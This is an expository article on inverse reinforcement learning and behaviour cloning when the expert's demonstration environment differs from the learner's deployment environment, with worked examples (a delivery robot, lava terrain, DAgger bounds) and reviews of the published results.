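# When the expert's environment is not the learner's: shared-environment assumptions in inverse reinforcement learning and apprenticeship learning

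## What the expert and the learner are assumed to share

Apprenticeship learning, also called imitation learning or learning from demonstration, means training a machine to do a task from recordings of someone who can already do it. The expert is the person, or sometimes another program, that performs the task, and the learner is the system trained on the recordings.

The method is most useful for tasks that people can do but cannot spell out. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives highway driving as an example. A driver balances speed against the distance to the car ahead, keeps clear of the kerb and of pedestrians, perhaps slightly prefers the middle lane, and tries not to change lanes too often. Abbeel and Ng say they could drive competently but could not say with confidence how much each of these should count, so good driving is easier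 to demonstrate than to specify.

Most guarantees in this field assume that the expert demonstrated in the environment where the learner will later act. Viano, Huang and colleagues write in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (2020) that almost all algorithms for inferring an expert's goals make this assumption, and that it rarely holds in the real world. Their example is a self-driving car that learns from someone driving a different car.

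An environment has several parts, which can change one at a time. Suppose a person drives a delivery robot by remote control around one district for a few weeks, while the robot records its sensor readings and the person's commands. The district during those weeks is the demonstration environment. Afterwards the robot has to deliver parcels on its own in the deployment environment, which may be the same streets in winter, or another town.

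### The task as a Markov decision process

The usual model of such a task is a Markov decision process (MDP), which has these parts:

- States: the situations the robot can be in, including its position, its speed and who is nearby.
- Actions: steer left or right, speed up, brake.
- Dynamics: the probabilities with which each action in each state leads to each next state. Braking on dry paving almost always stops the robot within a metre. On wet leaves it does so less often.
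- A starting distribution: the probability of beginning in each state.
- A reward: a number for each state (in some versions, for each state and action) that measures how well the task is going.
- A discount factor, a time limit, or both. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks a reward the later it arrives.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The best policy is the one with the highest expected discounted total,

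E[ R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + … ].

Changing the discount factor γ can change the best policy even when the reward stays the same. Suppose the robot can have a reward of 1 now or a reward of 2 ten steps later. With γ = 0.9, the later reward is worth 2 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.70, so the best policy is to take the 1. With γ = 0.99, it is worth about 1.81, so the best policy is to wait.

Nobody can write down a number for every situation in a city, so designers build the reward out of features. A feature is a measured property of a state, and the reward is a weighted sum of features:

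R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s).

Here each φ is a feature and each w is its weight. The features in Abbeel and Ng's driving example include whether the car has just hit another and whether it is in the middle lane. For the delivery robot, take three features that are each 1 or 0: on the pavement (weight 0.2), on grass (−0.3), and within half a metre of a pedestrian (−0.5). Driving along an empty pavement earns 0.2 per step. Passing within half a metre of someone on the pavement earns 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, the same as driving over empty grass. The learner has to work out the weights, which determine how the features trade off against each other. Because the reward is a weighted sum, a policy's score for given weights depends only on its feature expectations, the average discounted total of each feature it collects. Neural networks can replace the weighted sum, but *Inferring Transferable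 Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) still describes linear rewards as standard.

### Copying actions or inferring a reward

Engineers use the recordings in two main ways. One is behaviour cloning, which treats them as training data for supervised learning. The engineer collects pairs of states and expert actions, picks a model such as a neural network and a measure of the gap between the model's action and the expert's, and adjusts the model until the gap is small. This produces a policy without using a reward or the dynamics.

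Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward that would explain the expert's behaviour, then computes a policy that does well on that reward. In practice most algorithms alternate between the two steps, adjusting the reward weights and recomputing the policy until neither changes much. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) describes an early success with a remote-controlled helicopter. IRL recovered an expert pilot's preferences over 24 features, and reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a reward) then used them to teach the helicopter advanced manoeuvres.

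Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) compare cloning with IRL in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, using the example of a robot that must cross a city quickly and is given some of an expert's routes. Cloning might teach the robot to turn right at a particular intersection, which doesn't help at an intersection the expert never visited. With IRL, the robot could learn that the expert's routes tend to have high speed limits and few stop signs, and look for other routes with the same advantages.

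Many different rewards make the same policy optimal, so behaviour never singles out one. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell called this degeneracy when they set out the IRL problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). A reward of zero everywhere, for example, explains any behaviour, because it makes all policies equally good. Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that multiplying the reward by a positive number never changes the best policy, and neither does potential shaping, which adds a term that depends only on the change in some function of the state. Other differences between candidate rewards do change the best policy, perhaps only in states that the demonstrations never reached. Those differences may never affect a learner that stays in familiar states, but they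 may well affect one that moves to a new environment.

### An expert who makes mistakes

People driving robots sometimes take the wrong turn. If the learner's model of the expert allowed no mistakes, one bad turn could rule out every sensible reward. Many IRL methods therefore assume a soft-optimal expert, who chooses better actions more often, but not always, according to a known formula. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, write it as

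π(a | s) = exp( Q(s, a) / λ ) ÷ Σ exp( Q(s, a′) / λ ),

where the sum runs over all the actions a′ available in state s. Q(s, a) is the value of an action: the reward it brings at once plus the discounted value of whatever follows. The number λ is the temperature, which sets how erratic the expert is.

Suppose the person driving the robot reaches a junction where turning left has value 1 and turning right has value 0. At temperature 1, the exponentials of these values are e¹ ≈ 2.72 and e⁰ = 1, so the person turns left with probability 2.72 / 3.72 ≈ 0.73 and right with probability 0.27. At temperature 2 the probabilities are 0.62 and 0.38, and at temperature 0.5 they are 0.88 and 0.12. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of turning left approaches 1.

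A perfect expert who always turns left reveals only that left is at least as good as right. The soft-optimal expert's mistakes also reveal how much better left is, because the logarithm of the ratio 0.73 / 0.27 is about 1, which is the difference in value divided by the temperature. The probabilities don't reveal the values themselves, since 6 and 5 would give the same probabilities as 1 and 0. They also don't separate the size of the difference from the temperature, since values of 2 and 0 at temperature 2 would give the same probabilities again. This is why the usual analysis takes the temperature as known. Villin and colleagues make that assumption and show that a wrong temperature adds an error to their guarantees in proportion to the expert's resulting suboptimality. The formula also treats mistakes as random, but people's mistakes can be systematic. If the driver takes the same needless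 detour every day out of habit, the learner will infer that the driver prefers that route.

The demonstrations reveal differences between action values, which depend on both the reward and the dynamics. Turning left may be worth 1 because the left-hand street is pleasant to drive along, or because it leads to the customer's door. Both explanations fit the recordings equally well in the district where the person drove, but they imply different turns if the street closes halfway along. Cao and colleagues call separating immediate from future rewards the fundamental challenge of IRL. This difficulty is the main reason a change of environment can make a learned reward fail, as well as a copied policy.

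### The parts of an environment

Theoretical work tends to change one part at a time. Viano and colleagues model the expert and the learner as two MDPs that are identical except for their dynamics. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate, in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), consider a reward learned under one set of dynamics and used under another, and separately consider a change of discount factor. In practice, more things may differ between the expert and the learner.

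| What differs | What it threatens | Example with the delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting states | The policy, which lacks examples near the new starting points | The person always set off from the depot; the robot must also set off from customers' doors |
| States visited | The policy, in situations the expert never got into | The person kept to the middle of the pavement; the robot drifts to the kerb and has no example of steering back |
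| Layout | The policy, and any learned reward that includes credit for where a street used to lead | Builders fence off an alley that the person used as a short cut |
| Dynamics | The policy, and the learned reward for the same reason | Ice doubles the stopping distance |
| The learner's body | The policy, because the expert's actions are impossible or have other effects | The new model is wider and cannot turn on the spot |
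| Discount factor | The learned reward, whose weights may absorb the expert's impatience | The person thought one street ahead; the robot's planner weighs the whole route |
| Terrain types | The learned reward, because no demonstration fixed a weight for the new type | The old district had no gravel paths; the new one has many |
| Features measured | The description of the world, and any reward built on it | No sensor reading separates wet cement from dry |
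| Correlations between features | The policy or the learned reward, either of which may rest on the wrong cue | Every quiet street in the old district was well lit; in the new one the quiet streets are dark |

Some of these rows overlap. An MDP represents a wall as a set of moves with probability zero, so a new fence and an icy road both change the dynamics. A different body often does too. Gammelli and colleagues note a harder case, in which the expert is a human and the robot cannot execute the demonstrated actions at all. A reward that depends only on states is less affected by these differences than one that depends on actions. Viano and colleagues use state-only rewards because how good an action is depends on the dynamics, so a reward for taking it should not carry over to different dynamics.

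The second row is unusual because the environment itself has not changed. The learner's small errors take it to states the expert avoided, where it makes larger errors. This is a form of covariate shift, in which the states the learner meets differ from those seen in training but the right action in each state stays the same.

Unfamiliar terrain is easy to confuse with a missing feature. In the gravel example, the robot can detect gravel but lacks evidence about how bad it is, which a few demonstrations on gravel would supply. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, use new types of terrain to illustrate the same gap in hand-written rewards. With wet cement, the robot has no feature to attach a weight to, so more demonstrations will not help until somebody adds the missing measurement. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in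 the State of the World*, observe that reinforcement learning systems optimise only the features in the reward, not anything left out of it.

Correlated features cause trouble for both methods. If the quiet streets and the well-lit streets in the recordings were always the same ones, we cannot tell which feature the person cared about, and a cloned policy may respond only to the lamps. Gammelli and colleagues consider the large amount of task-irrelevant information in demonstrations one of the central difficulties of imitation.

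The table deliberately omits the true reward, what the person wanted while driving, because it stays the same in deployment. If customers in the new town want silence instead of the speed the old ones wanted, the robot needs new instructions, which better inference from the old recordings will not provide.

### The argument for learning a reward

The traditional reason to prefer IRL to cloning is that a reward survives such changes better than a policy does. Abbeel and Ng call the reward "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", a phrase that The Gradient's *Learning from humans* credits to Ng and Russell. Abbeel and Ng present this claim as a presupposition on which all of reinforcement learning is founded, not as a finding.

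Arora and Doshi take from Russell an argument for learning a reward rather than a policy. Even a slight change in the environment, such as more noise in the effects of actions, can make a learned policy useless, because there is no straightforward way to revise it. The same change leaves the reward unaffected. If new states appear, the reward only needs to be extended to them, while the policy may have to be discarded. For example, when a delivery robot's street is icy, "start braking two metres before the crossing" becomes a bad rule. A reward that penalises being on the crossing at the same time as a pedestrian still applies, and a robot that plans with it will brake sooner.

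This argument seems largely right about the true reward, but it leaves out some difficulties. The robot can brake sooner on ice only if it has a model of ice or can practise on it, and cloning requires neither. Extending the reward to a new state such as gravel is also hard when no one has specified the reward there.

The larger gap is between the true reward and the one the learner recovers. Any reward that reproduces the expert's behaviour is enough to imitate them in the same environment, but predicting what they would do elsewhere may require the specific reward they were pursuing. Cao and colleagues trace this worry to the economist Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that people's decision rules change when policy changes, so a model fitted to the old rules will mispredict under the new ones. Andreas Schlaginhaufen and Maryam Kamgarpour, in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered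 via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), say that the ambiguity of IRL leaves it unclear whether a learned reward transfers to new dynamics. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, report experiments in which their recovered rewards held up under changed dynamics, but Skalse and Abate prove that for a wide class of models of the expert, transfer cannot be guaranteed even when the two sets of dynamics are nearly the same.

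Villin and colleagues state the claim more carefully than the early papers did. They say that a cloned policy is tied to its training dynamics, while a reward can "in principle" transfer. One can test this by letting the learner plan in the deployment environment with its learned reward, then measuring how far the true reward it collects falls short of the maximum possible there. This shortfall is the transfer error. If the traditional argument holds for learned rewards as well as true ones, the error should stay small when the walls, the wheels or the ground change.

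## Abbeel and Ng's guarantee, and terrain the expert never met

Abbeel and Ng (2004) proved that a learner can do about as well as an expert on the expert's own reward without knowing that reward. Most steps of their short proof depend on the expert and the learner sharing an environment. Later work keeps the same set-up. *Quantum Algorithm for Apprenticeship Learning* (2025) starts from Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, and Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues (2019), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe*, speed it up while still observing the expert in the learner's own MDP.

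### The algorithm step by step

The learner has the complete MDP except for the reward weights. Each of the reward's k features lies between 0 and 1, and the absolute values of the true weights sum to at most 1.

Suppose a robot crosses a district where every square is pavement, grass or lava, with one feature for each terrain type. With γ = 0.9, the robot's three feature expectations always add up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The district where the expert drives has no lava.

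1. Estimate the expert's feature expectations, μ(expert), by averaging the discounted feature totals over the recordings. Say they come to (9, 1, 0), because the expert kept to the pavement except at one gap.
2. Pick any policy and compute its feature expectations. A robot that wanders at random might get (4, 6, 0).
3. Find the weights on which the expert outscores every policy found so far by the widest margin. The weights, taken as a vector, may have length at most 1. With only one rival, they point straight from the rival to the expert: (9, 1, 0) − (4, 6, 0) = (5, −5, 0), which is about (0.71, −0.71, 0) at length 1.
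4. Stop if the margin is at most ε, the error the engineer will accept.
5. Otherwise solve the MDP with those weights as the reward, add the resulting policy to the collection and go back to step 3.
6. At the end, mix the policies. Choose a probability for each so that their average feature expectations come as close as possible to the expert's. The robot draws one policy at the start of each trip and keeps to it.

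In this example the algorithm finishes quickly. Planning with (0.71, −0.71, 0) sends the robot along the pavement. If the gap is unavoidable, the robot gets (9, 1, 0), the same as the expert.

Abbeel and Ng call this the max-margin method, because step 3 is the calculation a support vector machine uses to separate two groups of points. Paul Christiano, in *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, interprets the weights as a classifier that distinguishes the expert from the learner's attempts, and step 5 as a search for a policy that the classifier misclassifies as the expert's.

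A simpler version, the projection method, keeps one running mixture of policies. At each iteration, it sets the reward weights to the expert's feature expectations minus the mixture's and solves the resulting MDP. It then moves the mixture towards the new policy, stopping at the point on the line between them that is nearest the expert. Zahavy and colleagues show that this is essentially the Frank–Wolfe method, a 1956 algorithm for minimising convex functions. They add steps that take probability away from bad early policies, which cuts the number of iterations from roughly 1/ε² to the order of log(1/ε).

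### Why matching the features is enough

Write V(π) for the discounted true reward that policy π collects on average, and w for the true weights. If the learner's feature expectations are within ε of the expert's, then

|V(π) − V(expert)| = |w·μ(π) − w·μ(expert)| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖μ(π) − μ(expert)‖ ≤ ε,

where ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. The true weights have length at most 1, and that is all the argument needs to know about them. It therefore covers every admissible reward at once.

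| Line of the argument | What it needs the expert and learner to share |
|---|---|
| V(π) is the expected total of R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + … | The starting distribution and the dynamics, which settle how often each state comes up, and the discount factor |
| That total equals w·μ(π) | The features, so that one set of weights applies to both |
| V(π) − V(expert) = w·(μ(π) − μ(expert)) | All of the above, if V(expert) is to mean the expert's score in the learner's environment |
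| The difference is at most ‖w‖ × ‖μ(π) − μ(expert)‖ | Nothing; this is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which holds for any two vectors |
| Some mixture of policies brings the distance below ε | The starting distribution and the dynamics, so that the learner could collect what the expert collected |
| The recordings give a good estimate of μ(expert) | The starting distribution and the dynamics, because the recordings are samples from them |

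The fifth line makes the algorithm terminate. Whenever the learner solves the MDP for some weights, the new policy scores at least as well on them as the expert did, because the learner could have chosen the expert's behaviour. Adding this policy brings the mixture closer to the expert. In a different environment, the expert's behaviour may not be available to the learner, and the margin can stop shrinking while it is still above ε.

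The guarantee depends just as much on the features. *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (2018) gives an example in which the learner has poorer features than the teacher, and a much worse policy matches the expert perfectly on the learner's features. Abbeel and Ng allow for small gaps of this kind. If the features capture the reward only approximately, the guarantee weakens in proportion to the largest error.

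They also work out how many recordings the learner needs. To come within ε of the expert with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ).

The bound comes from applying Hoeffding's inequality to each feature. The inequality limits how far an average of independent samples is likely to stray from its expected value. For four features, γ = 0.9, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 8/0.01 × log 160 ≈ 800 × 5.075, or about 4,060 recordings. No admissible reward can total more than 10 here, so those recordings limit the error to at most a tenth of that. Halving the error takes four times as many recordings.

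The learned weights may be wrong even when the guarantee holds. Abbeel and Ng say that the algorithm does not necessarily recover the underlying reward, and that their guarantee depends only on matching the feature expectations.

### The two experiments

In practice, the algorithm needed far fewer recordings than the bound requires. Abbeel and Ng first tested it on a 128 × 128 grid, divided into 64 blocks with one feature per block. About one block in ten carried a positive reward. The agent could move in four directions, but 30% of the time a move failed and sent it in a random direction. With γ = 0.99, the bound requires about 100,000 recordings to get within a tenth of the largest possible total, but the algorithm approached the expert's performance with only a few.

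Three simpler methods that copied the expert's actions did worse. One repeated the expert's action in any square the expert had visited and moved at random elsewhere, and it needed far more recordings than IRL. The other two used one rule for each block of squares, which was too crude, and they never matched IRL. The comparison somewhat favours IRL, because it could plan with the exact dynamics and the copying methods could not. Trips began at random squares all over the same map on which the learner was later scored, so the experiment does not test how the learner handles unfamiliar features.

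The other experiment used a simulated motorway. The car travelled at 25 metres per second, faster than the rest of the traffic, and could steer into any of three lanes or drive off the road on either side. One of the researchers drove for two minutes in each of five styles. The algorithm ran for 30 iterations per style, and the researchers then picked a policy for each by inspection. They judged that the policies reproduced all five styles, though they had no true reward to score them with. The collision figures below are scaled so that the five position features (three lanes and two roadsides) add up to 1.

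| Style | Expert's collisions | Learned policy's collisions | Learned weight on collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nice: avoid collisions, prefer the right lane | 0.0000 | 0.0001 | −0.0767 |
| Nasty: hit as many cars as possible | 0.1167 | 0.1332 | 0.2340 |
| Right lane, leaving the road to avoid cars | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | −0.1056 |
| Off the road, returning to hit cars | 0.0600 | 0.0569 | 0.1079 |
| Middle lane, ignoring other cars | 0.0600 | 0.0542 | 0.0094 |

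Abbeel and Ng note that the weights generally make intuitive sense, but that their theory "makes no guarantee about any set of weights w found". Some weights do not seem to match what the driver wanted. The middle-lane driver was indifferent to collisions, yet the collision weight is slightly positive. The nice driver preferred the middle lane to the left one, but the two weights are almost equal, at 0.0078 and 0.0077. Neither error visibly harmed the driving on the road where the algorithm learned the weights.

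### A weight of zero on lava

The guarantee covers a mixture of policies for the old map, but not the reward. A robot in a new district needs a new plan, and the obvious thing to reuse is the reward. Suppose an engineer uses the weights (0.71, −0.71, 0) in a district that does have lava.

The lava weight is zero because the training map has no lava. Every policy, including the expert's, therefore has a lava total of zero, so a weight on lava cannot widen the margin in step 3. It would only use up some of the permitted length, so the best weight is exactly zero. The projection method also gives zero, because it sets the weight by subtraction, here 0 − 0.

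This makes lava neutral, but grass costs 0.71 a step, so the robot will cross lava to stay off the grass.

Now suppose that the training map had some lava and the expert walked round it. The random policy might then get (4, 4, 2), and the weights would point along (9, 1, 0) − (4, 4, 2) = (5, −3, −2). Lava now has a negative weight because the random policy touched it and the expert never did. The nice driver's collision weight came out negative in the same way, even though the recording contained no collisions.

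Lava's weight may still be the wrong size. In this example grass gets −3 and lava only −2, so the robot would still rather cross lava than the same length of grass. The weights reflect how often the random policy entered each terrain, which has little to do with how much damage the terrain does. If the next policy took a short cut through lava on the training map, the algorithm would push lava's weight down further. If that policy happened to avoid lava, it could match the expert, and the algorithm would stop.

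Ellis, Wigness and colleagues (2021) produced the same failure with maximum entropy IRL in *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration*. As *Maximum Entropy Semi-Supervised Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, many policies can match the expert's features. Maximum entropy methods select what Gammelli and colleagues call the "least-committal" reward that fits. They adjust each feature's weight by the gap between the expert's total for that feature and the model's, so the weight keeps its initial value when both totals are zero.

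In an experiment by Ellis and colleagues, a person drove a simulated robot around a part of a village that had no mud, keeping almost entirely to asphalt. The learned weights were 0.567 for asphalt, −0.304 for grass and 0.000 for mud, so the robot preferred mud to grass. On three test routes elsewhere in the village, it spent 31%, 17% and 90% of its time in mud, averaged over five runs each. On the last route, it could have taken a slightly shorter path with no mud. The simulator gave the robot the exact terrain at every location, so poor vision does not explain the result. Ellis and colleagues point out that a different starting value for the mud weight might have kept the robot out of the mud, but would not solve the general problem of terrain whose reward is uncertain.

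A similar thing happened to a full-sized all-terrain vehicle in *TravSUITE* (Triest, Shaban and colleagues, 2026). *TravSUITE* recorded about four hours of expert off-road driving, trained a neural network on roughly half of it and sent the vehicle round a 1.4 km course. The training data contained no traffic cones. The network was "overly optimistic" about them, and the vehicle planned a path straight through them. The argument for an exact zero does not apply here, because a network has no separate weight for cones, but the gap in the demonstrations is the same. When the planner also allowed for uncertainty in the predicted costs, the vehicle went round the cones through the grass. It had no collisions on the course with this allowance and two without it, though this appears to be one run of each.

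Learned rewards work much better when only the arrangement of the terrain is new. *Learning Autonomy* (2025) describes an off-road planner trained on five minutes of data about water, rock, mud and impassable ground, including which to choose where two of them met. It handled patches of those terrains in shapes and sizes absent from the training data. *Solving Real Problems on a Real System* reports that maximum margin planning, a related method, learned from one set of examples to follow roads and from another to stay under cover of vegetation, and did both in regions it had not seen. So the weights seem to transfer reasonably well if the demonstrations covered every terrain the robot will encounter.

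The robot can also request the demonstrations it lacks. In *Active Learning from Demonstration for Robust Autonomous Navigation*, Silver, Bagnell and Stentz (2012) had their system request demonstrations on concepts that were new to it or uncertain. They report that it generalised better and took less of the expert's time.

### Matching the old features on a new map

The engineer could discard the learned weights and look for a policy on the new map that collects what the expert collected on the old one. The inequality still holds, because it depends only on the vectors. If the true weights are 0.1 for pavement, −0.1 for grass and −0.8 for lava, the expert earned 0.8 by collecting (9, 1, 0), and a robot that collects the same on the new map also earns 0.8.

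That may be a poor target. The expert crossed grass only because the old pavement had a gap. If the new pavement has no gap, the robot could stay on it and collect (10, 0, 0), worth 1.0. To match the expert, it would have to drive onto grass it could have avoided.

On other maps, matching is impossible. In one experiment in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning through Implicit Imitation* (2011), obstacles that existed only for the learner made the expert's whole path unusable. A different starting point can also make matching impossible. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) includes a test in which the expert starts at the root of a small tree and always goes to the best of four end points. The learner starts one step along the other branch, so it can reach only two of the other end points, and it cannot tell from the demonstrations which of those two is better.

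When no exact match is possible, the closest one can be a bad choice. Suppose the new map has two routes, with feature expectations (5, 5, 0) and (7, 1, 2). The algorithm picks the second because it is closer to the expert's (9, 1, 0), at a distance of 2.8 compared with 5.7. But the second route goes through lava and is worth −1.0, while the first, which crosses grass instead, is worth 0. The algorithm makes this mistake because the distance measure counts two units of lava the same as two units of missing pavement.

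Christiano gives a similar example from a video game. If the human player sometimes collects a star and the learner cannot, collecting stars distinguishes the human from the learner. A learner trained to pursue stars may then score very few points, even if it could have matched the human's score by other means.

### Knowing which features are good

Umar Syed and Robert Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007), also assume that the expert acts "in the same environment". They object that the 2004 guarantee keeps the learner's performance close to the expert's even when the expert performs badly.

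Syed and Schapire assume that the engineer knows the sign of each feature, meaning whether more of it is good or bad. The learner then plays a game against an opponent who picks weights, consistent with those signs, that make the learner do as badly as possible relative to the expert. The learner can always at least equal the expert. If some policy beats the expert on every feature, it is better whatever the weights are, and the learner can choose it. With k features, the number of iterations grows with log k, while the 2004 bound grows with k log k.

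In Syed and Schapire's driving simulator, one expert drove slowly, hit other cars 2.23 times a second and left the road 8 times a second. Abbeel and Ng's projection method copied all of this, while Syed and Schapire's game-theoretic method drove at medium speed, hit nothing and stayed on the road. If the engineer doesn't know whether a feature should raise or lower the reward, Syed and Schapire advise including both the feature and its negative. Doing this for every feature removes their method's advantage, and the learner goes back to mimicking the expert.

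Knowing whether each feature is good or bad would help a little with lava. The game algorithm starts every feature at the same weight and changes the weights only by multiplication, so a feature marked as bad always keeps some negative influence, even if no policy ever encounters it. If the engineer reused those weights in the new district, the robot would penalize lava, though by an arbitrary amount. This works only if somebody thought to list lava as a feature.

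Syed and Schapire also run the game without an expert. The learner finds the policy that does best under the worst weights with the given signs, which in their simulator meant driving as fast as possible without risking a collision or leaving the road. An engineer could run this version directly on the new map, since it does not use a demonstration environment, but the robot would learn nothing from an expert about the features' relative importance.

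## Copied actions: a drifting driver, a brake light and a bad guide

Behaviour cloning does not infer a reward function, so it cannot put the wrong weight on lava. It fails in other ways, one of which can occur even when the environment stays the same.

### How small errors add up

Under covariate shift, one error makes the next more likely. A delivery robot trained only on recordings of driving along the middle of the pavement has no example of steering back from the kerb.

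Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a bound on the damage, which Ross and Bagnell had proved in earlier work. Let a trip last T steps, each costing between 0 and 1, and let J be the expected total cost. Let ε be how often the clone's action differs from the expert's, averaged over the states the expert visits. An engineer can estimate ε from recordings left out of the training data. Then

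J(clone) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε.

The argument is short if the expert always takes the same action in a given state. Until its first mistake, the clone behaves like the expert, so it meets the same states. The chance that the first mistake comes at step t is therefore at most ε_t, the clone's error rate on the expert's states at that step. At worst, the clone never recovers and loses 1 at every remaining step, which adds at most T to its total loss. Summing over the trip, the expected added loss is at most T × (ε₁ + … + ε_T). The error rates average ε, so their sum is Tε and the bound is T²ε.

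With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the bound is 100 mistakes, one at every step. A clone can reach this bound if it always takes the wrong turning at the first step but would act perfectly in the other 99 states along the expert's route. Its error rate on the recordings is 1%, but it never reaches those 99 states, so every step goes wrong. If the clone instead has a 1% chance at each step of making a mistake it can't recover from, about 37 of the 100 steps go wrong on average. Ross and colleagues also cite a sequence-prediction example by Kääriäinen, whose formula gives about 29 mistakes for the same ε and T.

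Counting mistakes works for choices such as left or right, but not for steering angles, because a cloned angle almost never matches the expert's exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) constructs tasks in which the expert never strays in one direction, so the recordings don't show how to correct a deviation in that direction. If the learner's policy is smooth, a tiny deviation then grows exponentially with the length of the trip.

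### Asking the expert about the learner's own states

The remedy that Ross and colleagues propose is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. Train a clone on the expert's recordings.
2. Let the clone drive, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what they would have done in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data and train a new clone.
5. Repeat from step 2, and finally keep the clone that does best in validation.

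In early rounds the expert can take the controls part of the time, so that a poor clone doesn't fill the data with situations a better one would never get into.

For this method, ε measures disagreement with the expert on the learner's own states, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Suppose the expert drives the whole of one trip, the clone drives the first step of the next trip and the expert the rest, the clone drives the first two steps of the trip after that, and so on. Giving the clone one more step matters only if it disagrees with the expert at that step, in which case it adds at most u to the total cost. Over T steps, the extra cost is at most uTε.

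If u = 1, ε = 0.01 and T = 100, this bound is 1, compared with 100 for cloning. The improvement depends on whether the expert can recover from a wrong action. A robot that drifts towards the kerb can steer back within a few steps, so u is small. If one wrong action can put the robot under a lorry, u may be as large as 100, and the bound is no better than the one for cloning.

The comparison also makes DAgger look slightly better than it should, because the two error rates are measured on different states. A policy that is right 99% of the time in the middle of the pavement may well do worse at the kerb. DAgger guarantees an error close to that of the best policy the engineer's model can represent, measured on all the states collected, plus a constant. The number of rounds it needs grows roughly in proportion to uT.

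Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game, Super Tux Kart, using a track that floats in space. A person demonstrated the steering. Ordinary cloning did not improve with more laps, because the laps were nearly all alike and showed no recoveries from mistakes. After 15 rounds of DAgger, with one lap per round, the kart never fell off the track.

They had a similar result in Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a planning program with full access to the game's state. The planner always jumped well before it reached an obstacle, so the clone had no example of what to do when it stood against one, and it often stayed there. DAgger's policies got stuck too at first, but DAgger then added the planner's actions for those positions to the training data. With the best version of DAgger, Mario travelled about 3,000 units per stage, where the average stage was 4,200 to 4,300 units long.

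A planning program can answer thousands of such questions, but people find it much harder to say what they would do at each moment while someone else is steering.

### When a simulator can replace the expert

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) ask in *Feedback in Imitation Learning* when an engineer can avoid these extra questions. They distinguish three regimes, assuming unlimited data in each.

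| Regime | Can the learner's model represent the expert's policy? | Did the expert visit the states the learner reaches? | Bound on cloning's extra cost | What stops errors compounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Yes | Not needed for their argument | Zero, because ε can fall to zero | Plenty of recordings |
| Goldilocks | No | Yes, if only rarely | The smaller of TCuε and T²ε | The recordings and a simulator |
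| Hard | No | No | T²ε | An expert who answers questions |

The learner visits any state at most C times as often as the expert did. If the robot spends 5% of its time near the kerb and the person spent 0.5%, then C is at least 10. With C = 10, u = 1, ε = 0.01 and T = 100, cloning's extra cost is at most 10.

Spencer and colleagues propose a family of methods called ALICE for the Goldilocks regime. The simplest version runs the learner in a simulator and estimates how much more often it visits each recorded state than the expert did. It then retrains the learner on the same recordings, giving more weight to states the learner visits more often, so a few seconds of recorded driving near the kerb might count ten times over. Because the new policy visits different states, the method recalculates the weights and repeats the process. The extra cost is at most Tu(ε + γ), where γ is the error in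 estimating the weights. If γ is zero, the bound in the example above is 1, the same as for DAgger.

The simulator supplies the learner's states, and the old recordings supply the expert's actions. If the person never went near the kerb, the recordings contain no examples from there to reweight, however good the simulator is. The method also needs a simulator that closely matches the environment where the robot will act, which is a strong requirement when the engineer is unsure what that environment will be like.

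Spencer and colleagues could not show ALICE's advantage on the usual benchmarks because plain cloning left little room for improvement. With 25 expert recordings, cloning scored 3,258 on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, where the expert scored 3,554. On a simulated running robot, cloning scored 4,605 and the expert 4,487. They conclude that these benchmarks belong to the Easy regime and do not capture the compounding errors that engineers see on real vehicles.

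### Learners that cannot copy the expert

In the Easy regime, the length of the trip may not matter at all. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) shows this for cloning with the logarithmic loss, which scores a policy by the logarithm of the probability it gave to each of the expert's actions. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, restate the result. Scale the total reward of a trip to lie between 0 and 1. With n recordings and N candidate policies, one of which is the expert's, the clone falls short of the expert by at most

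√( 2 log(N/δ) / n )

with probability at least 1 − δ. For a thousand policies, a thousand recordings and δ = 0.05, that is about 0.14, whether a trip has ten steps or ten thousand. The T²ε bound still stands, but it takes the error rate as given and assumes the worst about where the errors fall.

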